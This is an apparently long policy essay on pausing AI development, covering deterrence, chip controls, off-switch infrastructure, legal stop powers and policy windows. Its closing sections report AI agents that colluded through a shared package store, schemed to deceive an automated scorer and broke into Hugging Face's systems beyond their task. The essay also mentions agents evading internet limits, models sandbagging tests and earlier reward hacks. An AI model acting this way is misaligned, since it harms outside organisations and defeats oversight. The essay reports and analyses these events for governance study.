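Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states might hold each other back without a treaty. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to win lasting dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Because each state expects to be stopped, none has much reason to try. To prevent an accidental war, the three want states to announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough transparency that rivals do not attack by mistake.

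Deterring rivals with the threat of attack requires much less trust than Plan A, so it appeals to people who doubt that Washington and Beijing will sign any agreement. But a state can deter only what it can detect. Recursive self-improvement might happen inside existing data centres, with no new construction visible by satellite, and a rival would have only about a year to detect it, agree on what it meant and act. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, since ordinary commercial progress leads towards the same systems. Deterrence might hold for years or fail in a week, so nobody can estimate how many months of delay it would provide. Lifland's figures for Plan B suggest that an actual campaign of sabotage might add one or two years.

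### How much time each measure buys

The table below gives rough time gains compared with a one-year takeoff. Most come from subtracting that year from Lifland's estimates. The figure for research computing power is based on a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which estimates that a tenfold cut would slow the takeoff about sixfold (80% range: 3.5 to 8). If smaller cuts follow the same curve, reducing research's share of computing power from a half to a tenth would slow the takeoff about 3.5 times.

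| Measure | Who must act | Rough gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy limits on chip supply | US, China and the chip-making countries | 15 to 30 years, on one supporter's guess |
| Plan A | US and China | 5 years of takeoff (10 years to superintelligence in the scenario) |
| Cutting research to a tenth of computing power | US | About 2.5 years, if no rival overtakes |
| Sabotaging China | US | 1 to 2 years |
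| A 60 to 90 day wait, applied four times | US | 8 to 12 months at most |
| Domestic regulation (Plan C+) | US | About 6 months |
| Spending a company's lead | One company | About a month |

These gains look small beside recent progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of a little over four months on a stricter version of the measure. At four months per doubling, a single wait of 60 to 90 days equals between half and three-quarters of a doubling. The delay from domestic regulation equals one and a half doublings, and Plan A's five years equal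 fifteen. METR's tasks have since become too short to measure the best models reliably, so these comparisons show only the rough scale.

Whether a small gain is useful depends on how fast alignment research moves. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk because current models, unlike those of 2023, are good subjects for research. His waiting period falls short of that unless developers go through many generations of models. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade might be too short for human researchers alone, but would probably be enough if they had trustworthy AIs to help.

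### Whether rivals would catch up

A country that slows down alone can use up only the lead it has, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months for the US. Amodei argues, according to Mowshowitz, that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips. The think tank IFP also recommends extending the American lead to gain time. The AI Futures Project says that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and benefit from leaked algorithms. If so, the six-month estimate is too low, since it assumes that China keeps its present speed.

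Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, questions the assumption that each side must race whatever the other does. In his example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10% and neither dominates. You have reason to race if your rival does, but if it goes slowly, racing adds 40 points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. A government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat can therefore lead the rival to do so.

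The case for slowing down together also depends heavily on how dangerous governments think AI is. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at something less than 1, and a shared outcome at the midpoint between those two worlds. With Carlsmith's numbers, slowing down together beats racing alone if the government values its rival's world at more than about 0.11. If it thinks the risks are five times lower, 10% from racing and 2% from going slowly, it would have to value that world at more than 0.84, and few governments value a rival's lead that highly. A deal therefore needs leaders who take the danger seriously, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who does not may race regardless.

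A country could also cheat on a deal in secret. The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of winning below 10%, since it must stay hidden and still progress quickly. One reader objected that China could gain from a deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. That is true, but the deal would also slow China's open projects.

A deal may break down even if all the partners are honest. *AI 2040* estimates a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy needs. *AI 2040* does not claim that this change is likely. It suggests that a complete halt might be better if it lasted, but prefers Plan A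 because of the risk of collapse. A deal that keeps improving AI up to the human level will have produced more alignment research by the time it breaks down.

### Whether computing power would pile up

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, calls the extra chips in Plan A "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents when the declarations begin and 60 billion by 2034, roughly 200 times as many. If the rules collapsed, developers could immediately use those chips for AI research. If the estimate of a sixfold change in speed for each tenfold change in computing power also holds for increases, ten times as many chips would shorten a one-year takeoff to two months.

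Plan A's answer is to destroy the new data centres. This has to work during a crisis between two nuclear powers, and some critics doubt the plan would ever be put in place. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one who could not see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres sited there because Canada is a soft target. Limiting the number of chips avoids the problem but makes economic growth much slower. A domestic cap on research creates a milder version of the problem, because chips that serve customers today can go back to research as soon as the law lapses.

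A faster takeoff is also not necessarily more dangerous, because researchers would enter it knowing more about alignment than they do now. How far this offsets the extra speed depends on how much they learn during the delay, which also determines whether the delay was worthwhile.

### Whether better algorithms would defeat the limits

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of about 59,000, enough to put dangerous training within reach of people no inspector is watching. If regulators slowed the trend twofold, the most the critic of Plan A expects, the factor would be 243, and if they slowed it sixfold, it would be about 6.

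Plan A relies on published research to weaken the incentive to hunt for secret algorithms, and on regulators to reject dangerous methods. Romeo Dean, one of its authors, has conceded that the regulators would matter more than publication. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks publication itself is the danger. He wants penalties for spreading new methods and thinks disaster is almost certain if laboratories continue at close to their present pace. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims, but said he was open to them if the political will appeared. A reader who defended Plan A thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computation, in which case controlling chips would slow that progress too, but nobody has tested the figure at the relevant scale.

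### Whether weak measures use up the political will

A government that passes a modest law may think it has dealt with the problem. In Plan A's scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. Amodei's essays give pessimists a more immediate reason for concern because he combines his call for speed limits with an argument against any pause. A legislator who accepts both becomes less likely to support a halt.

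But partial measures could also make a halt easier. Inspectors, chip registers and embedded evaluators would help a government that later decided to stop. Greenblatt argues that a poorly implemented Plan A could improve over time, because verification and transparency provide much of the benefit by themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would succeed as written, told Mowshowitz's readers that attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut development down.

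Carlsmith supports restraint but warns that a badly designed measure could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and that an international one could concentrate power over AI in too few hands. He is more hopeful about domestic rules, and thinks it reasonable to ask AI companies for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power, approved by a neutral third party. He accepts that the downsides of some forms of restraint may outweigh the benefits even when a serious risk of misalignment remains. But he objects to people who agree that survival might require slowing down and still refuse to prepare for it, because in the cases where slowing down is necessary, he writes, "our plan is to die".

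## Building the power to stop AI development at short notice

Many people accept that slowing down may one day be necessary but do not think the danger is great enough yet. MIRI's proposal for an "off switch" could win some of them over. Governments would first build the means to stop dangerous development, and decide later whether to use them. In the *Summary* of its 2025 report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI argues that governments should begin now because the work could take years, and that they can begin without a global consensus on a halt. It also expects the idea to attract people who worry more about terrorism or geopolitical instability than about extinction.

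In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the frontier developers asked for something similar, urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so people could sign whatever they thought of the risks. MIRI wants more than this, but Barnett (2026), who works there, says in *The Closing Window* that governments need largely the same equipment to slow or steer AI as to halt it.

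### MIRI's four futures

MIRI's report compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the switch together and probably then use it for a long moratorium, during which work on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, could continue. In the "US National Project", the US races to superintelligence, perhaps through a central programme like the Manhattan Project, and tries to control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves most decisions to the companies, which was roughly what governments were doing when MIRI wrote the summary in April 2026. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening or attacking rival projects, as under MAIM.

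MIRI judges each scenario by the risk of losing control of AI, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. It expects a US National Project to end with AIs in power, because the winner of the race would not know how to control them. The US would also have trouble measuring its lead, since models may deliberately underperform on tests. The Light-Touch scenario carries slightly less risk of war and lock-in but does nothing about loss of control, and openly released powerful models would help people who want to make biological weapons. Sabotage might keep capabilities low, but it could start a war, and countries might still build dangerous systems for ordinary economic reasons.

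This ranking depends heavily on MIRI's belief that building superintelligence soon would probably cause extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might prefer Light-Touch but still want an off switch as insurance. Most of the off switch's parts are compatible with the other futures. For example, a country that wants to deter its rivals has to know where their chips are, and a national project has to protect its models from theft.

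### Finding the chips and watching the data centres

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 technical measures and gave each a preliminary grade for readiness. They graded 15 high (no technological hurdle remains), 12 medium (engineers still have significant work to do) and 8 low (no working prototype exists).

Authorities can shut down only the chips they can find. They could start with the sales records of manufacturers and distributors and check them through inspections. Barnett and colleagues graded both methods high. They gave a medium grade to moving the chips into a small number of registered data centres, which is harder, and a low grade to chips that securely report their own location.

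Waiting makes AI chips harder to find. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett warns that the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly and that smuggled chips may appear in no formal record. States that expect a ban might also hoard chips or refuse to open military sites to inspectors. He would therefore limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, since they could rent computing power over the internet instead, and require new chips to stop working if their location cannot be verified.

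Once inspectors know where the large data centres are, they can watch them in person or with tamper-resistant cameras. Operators could also install kill switches on the chips, or limit the connections between chips so that they cannot easily train a large model together. Barnett and colleagues gave such controls a high grade. If rival governments trust none of these measures, they can cut the power and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips are off, but everyone would then lose the use of existing AI models as well.

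### Checking what the chips compute

Governments would much rather stop training and let people keep using finished models (inference). But an operator might claim to be serving customers while secretly training a new model.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says an automated check would need at least one of three methods to work. Operators could prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation their chips can do. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would keep destroying a half-trained model. Or a trusted machine could recompute the outputs and leave so little room for hidden data (less than 0.01%) that chips could not exchange what training requires. The post reports no known prototype that met any of these standards.

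AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for new verification technology. The US and China could place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. That should be enough to catch a frontier training run, which involves many people and takes months, but a small team with an efficient method would be easier to miss. The companies would also have to let a foreign government read their secrets, which might be harder to win agreement for than any of the missing technology. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

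### Stopping the production of training chips

Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by limiting the supply of new chips. Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on making AI chips. They expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. Rivals can confirm by satellite, or from electricity use, that a factory has closed. *We need a hardware moratorium now* also argues that chip factories, unlike data centres, are hard to hide. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research, but only if it comes soon enough.

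In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a gentler version, called a "hardwired pause". For perhaps ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train models. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus.

To train a model, chips run it on examples, work out how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjust the weights, constantly exchanging results with thousands of other chips. To use a finished model, chips only have to run it with the weights fixed. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could go further and make chips that run only approved models.

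Building a model's weights into a chip's circuitry could limit the chip to that model. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the start-up Taalas has made a chip, the HC1, that permanently contains a small Meta model called Llama 3.1 8B and can run no other. Taalas claims it runs that model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published an independent test. The chip also has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves, so the model's behaviour is not completely fixed.

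Such chips make little commercial sense today because better models soon supersede the one inside. In an op-ed carried by Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out that a pause would remove this problem. But buying today's inference chips would not be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, warns that customers could probably repurpose some of them for training. It estimates that chips designed to be bad at training would take one to four years.

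### The bottlenecks, and why a pause might last ten years

The plan relies on the small number of companies that can supply a chip factory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets their mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92% and finds that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators.

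Restricting some of these bottlenecks would hurt the rest of the economy less than restricting others. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Restrictions on packaging and memory would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while closing the logic factories would also stop production of many other electronics.

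Fithian and Holliday expect a long pause mainly because they think cheating would be conspicuous. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. An evader who wanted to go well beyond it would need more, and would have to hide the training run while pretending to do lucrative inference. Businesses also report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to write off its cost, which leaves a paper trail. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to copy the supply chain. According to Fithian, China has come closest but still needs foreign components.

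A hardwired pause would also avoid the build-up of chips that Davidson calls Plan A's "dry tinder". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that, with each year of build-up, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier more quickly. Under a hardwired pause, the stock of chips that can train AI models would shrink as owners retired old ones.

The proposal assumes that the US and China would both want a pause if each could verify the other's compliance, but not that they trust each other. Holliday thinks the US could pause alone for a while, but not for ten years. Countries would also need a fairly complete count of existing training chips, and would have to keep those chips under inspection until replacements arrived. The proposal acknowledges that governments may lack the patience for this.

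### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

All these controls become much weaker once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett estimates that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Ordinary training already spreads copies across many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

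Barnett and colleagues rated readiness to protect model weights from theft as medium, and readiness to limit the damage after a theft, for example with models that run only on particular hardware, as low. If a rogue AI stayed in data centres, shutting it down would be fairly simple. If it spread to personal computers, governments might have to consider switching off parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic pulses, and Barnett and colleagues are not sure that even this is feasible. An off switch is therefore much more useful before anyone trains such a model.

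### Who could order a stop

The US government has already taken two frontier models offline. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to selected organisations. The directive barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

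Export law works quickly, but it is a poor way to stop AI development. The directive covered only foreign access, so a company that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans. It also did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. The government never published the directive or explained its legal basis. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 the same month, but under voluntary agreements.

Other US laws might reach further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That power is better suited to cutting off foreign customers or suppliers than to banning domestic training. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first and direct how they allocate materials and facilities. President Biden used it in 2023 to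 make developers report large training runs, but it is not clear that the act also lets a president forbid research. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions training runs or the allocation of computing power. Courts would probably have to decide whether either act could be used to halt AI training.

Congress has not filled the gap. Perez finds that an executive order signed a week before the June directive does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is simple enough for a short law. It would require companies to use all their computing power for inference until regulators had better rules ready.

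The executive branch might also act before there is a law. In an example in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the executive branch asks companies, on national security grounds, to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers any company that does business in the US or uses American-made chips, and the US warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not pause too. Companies could ignore the request without breaking the law.

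The European Commission has a clearer mandate. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers depend largely on the provider offering the model in the EU, so an American developer whose model was withdrawn could continue training a successor in the United States.

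Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven include a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. He recommends an emergency power to order whoever runs the infrastructure to carry out a stop, a duty to keep systems stoppable, and access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence that would justify a stop. For an international halt, countries would also have to agree on who decides. MIRI's draft treaty gives that role to a council led by the US and China.

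### How long the parts would take

MIRI graded the technology but did not give a timetable. In the table below, the time for inference-only chips is MIRI's estimate, and the time for the chip register comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario. The other times are rough inferences from the grades and the events described above.

| Part | Readiness in 2025 | Rough time to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
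| Register of large chip holdings | High | About a year |
| Inspectors and controls in large data centres | High | Months |
| Automatic checks on what chips compute | Low | Years |
| Closing chip factories | High | Weeks or months |
| Inference-only chips | Medium | 1 to 4 years, then years to replace old chips |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Medium | Probably years |
| A US law with a clear power to stop | Not graded | Months at best |

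Determined governments could therefore have a crude way to stop AI development in about a year. It would consist of a list of large data centres, inspectors on site and the authority to cut the power. Most of the parts that take longest would let people keep using AI during a stop. Without them, a stop would be so expensive that governments might never order one.

### Abuse of the power

An authority that can switch off anyone's AI could also use that power to punish a company or weaken a rival. MIRI accepts that centralised control risks authoritarian lock-in, but considers the risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together before any of them gains a decisive advantage.

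The June episode suggests a more ordinary kind of abuse. Perez notes that the government cited a known way around Anthropic's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Published evidence and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of abuse, but an appeal would have to follow the stop, because a court case could outlast the emergency.

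Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that a long pause could also turn companies that already have approved models into privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted by the L.A. Times, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI already want regulation that they can control and that would keep competitors out.

### Cheating and cheaper training

Sceptics often point to nuclear weapons. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with stopping others. Four countries in more than half a century is still slow by the standards of AI, and most pessimists would be satisfied with a delay that long. But an AI halt would need a better record than the treaty's, since a single violation could produce a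 superintelligence.

Better algorithms are the more serious threat to a decade-long pause. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain, which is at the low end of estimates that go up to sixtyfold, according to Barnett. Suppose a run like Astra's takes 100,000 chips today. At a threefold gain each year, it would take about 3,700 chips after three years, about 410 after five and two after ten. At sixtyfold, it would take about 28 after two years.

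Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Eichengreen and his co-authors also say their estimate of a decade or more depends on the pace of this progress.

Inference-only chips leave another gap. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) sees this as a problem for laws based on the scale of training. Holliday argues that AIs could not improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. But they could still use them to look for better algorithms, and Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress that way. If today's best models are already close to that point,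 a pause would also need limits on what people use them for. A country could break those limits with far fewer chips than it would need to break a ban on training, at least until someone wanted to train a model with the new algorithms.

*AI breakout time* concludes that the more capable models are when development stops, the less time anyone who broke the pause would need to build a dangerous one, because each new model speeds up work on the next.

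### A switch that nobody presses

The power to stop is useless if nobody is willing to use it. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually did, but McCluskey died ten days later. Anyone present was allowed to press the button and would have lost almost nothing by doing so.

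Stopping AI would cost a great deal. The L.A. Times reported that when Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, Nvidia's shares fell 3% on the next trading day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, and Trump defended his light-touch approach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Investors have committed money on this scale because they expect AI to keep improving, so the political difficulty of a stop may grow faster than governments can build the means to carry one out.

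A switch that leaves existing services running would be easier to use. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the L.A. Times that a pause in developing new models would not materially slow the industry, because current models could continue to serve customers. This favours the hardwired pause over cutting the power.

Leaders would also need to recognise when to act. MIRI thinks a warning shot might persuade them, but wants governments to be ready to act without one, because a catastrophe may come first. Officials could agree in advance on the test results that would trigger a pause, leaving less to argue about when the results arrived. Barnett and colleagues graded the task of defining such thresholds as medium. In his later paper, Barnett doubts that anyone can yet say how capable a model must be to speed up AI research catastrophically on its own. He therefore advises governments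 to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

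## Whether an AI crisis would open the way to a halt

A crisis might change the minds of leaders who refuse a halt today, so some pessimists plan for a warning shot, an AI-caused incident short of catastrophe. They want to have in place, when it comes, draft laws and treaties, working institutions, and messengers whom officials trust. The plan needs little political will in advance, but it works only if the crisis comes in time, people blame AI development for it, and leaders in both Washington and Beijing respond by halting that development.

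### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that flow largely independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists refine proposals for years, mostly unnoticed. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, elections and changes of government. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, and an advocate can attach a finished proposal to the newly urgent problem.

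Opportunities for policy change usually pass quickly, because attention shifts elsewhere or because the government does something and officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Specialists rarely have time to write a good proposal from scratch, so governments tend to adopt one that already exists, even if it fits the problem badly.

Kingdon's theory explains past reforms better than it predicts new ones, and it describes a single government. An international halt would need policy windows to open in Washington and Beijing at about the same time. If an American company caused the crisis, Chinese leaders might see it as an American problem.

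### What people would prepare

RAND Europe's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covers how to detect that an AI system has escaped control, alert people with the authority to act, and contain the damage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the US government could do this in three scenarios: a loss of control, the theft of a dangerous model, and the spread of biological weapons. Both works are mainly about handling an emergency, and emergency plans normally end with everyone going back to what they were doing before, so a pessimist who wants a halt needs something more.

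The extra preparation would include a short emergency law, a treaty text that diplomats have already discussed, and the means to carry out a halt (the off switch). A government could use existing texts such as MIRI's draft treaty and the October proposal for inference-only chips. Advocates would also need relationships with officials of both parties, since few politicians will take advice in a crisis from someone they have just met.

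Independent investigators matter too, because the company responsible for an incident has an interest in how people explain it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and let outsiders lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR wants those outsiders to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, without which they might find out what an AI did but not why it did it.

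### What past disasters changed

The thalidomide disaster fits Kingdon's theory well. Women who took the drug during pregnancy, mostly in Europe, gave birth to thousands of babies with severe deformities. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices, and opponents had gutted his bill by the summer of 1962. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the US market. President Kennedy signed a drug law less than three months later. It required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, though the problem with thalidomide was its safety, and it left out Kefauver's main measures on prices.

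Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident is closer to a halt. Within days of the accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had weakened it only months before the accident, so the policy was ready to restore. A large anti-nuclear movement had also kept the issue in national politics for decades. But most other nuclear countries kept their reactors. China stopped approving new plants in March 2011 and started again in late 2012.

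The Covid-19 pandemic did much less to restrict the research that some people blamed for it. US intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan or from animals. Governments agreed on no international limit on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and the US suspended federal funding for the riskiest ones only in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. Yet in October 2014 it had paused funding for some of this research after safety lapses at government laboratories. The lapses killed nobody, but the laboratories were clearly at fault. Three or four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a clear cause can matter more than the number of deaths.

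### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had an unusually clear cause. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

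OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 of them used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

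Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they organised large projects to deceive it. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help the group.

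On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face on the open internet. The agents attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as many news reports assumed. About 700 agents took part, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because it might help their peers. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

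When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents, and it took responsibility publicly on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

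The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They had to let the company redact non-public information, but said they had noted any important redactions. They also used AI models to help read the transcripts. Wijk told a reporter that these models were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

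People disagree about what the incident shows. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks it was much worse than anything previously on the public record. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) compares it with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which single agents typically edited a test or looked up an answer. From that starting point, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. A reader offered a less sinister explanation, though the harm to Hugging Face is the same under either view. The reader suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information helped them do it.

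How officials respond to an AI crisis depends on what they think caused it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. If officials think that OpenAI's safeguards were simply too weak, they will ask for stronger ones. They are likely to consider a halt only if they think that developers cannot reliably control what their models try to do.

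### What followed

The developers reacted first. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack.

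On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in tests. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work quickly. But OpenAI decided when to stop, and it would also decide when its safeguards were good enough to start again.

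Employees and executives also asked for government help. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute reports in Townhall that more than 1,300 employees eventually signed the July letter on pacing AI development. He says Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's September essay within days. He also mentions a September poll in which a majority overall and among Trump voters favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, though he does not name the pollster.

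Trump invited the companies to the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

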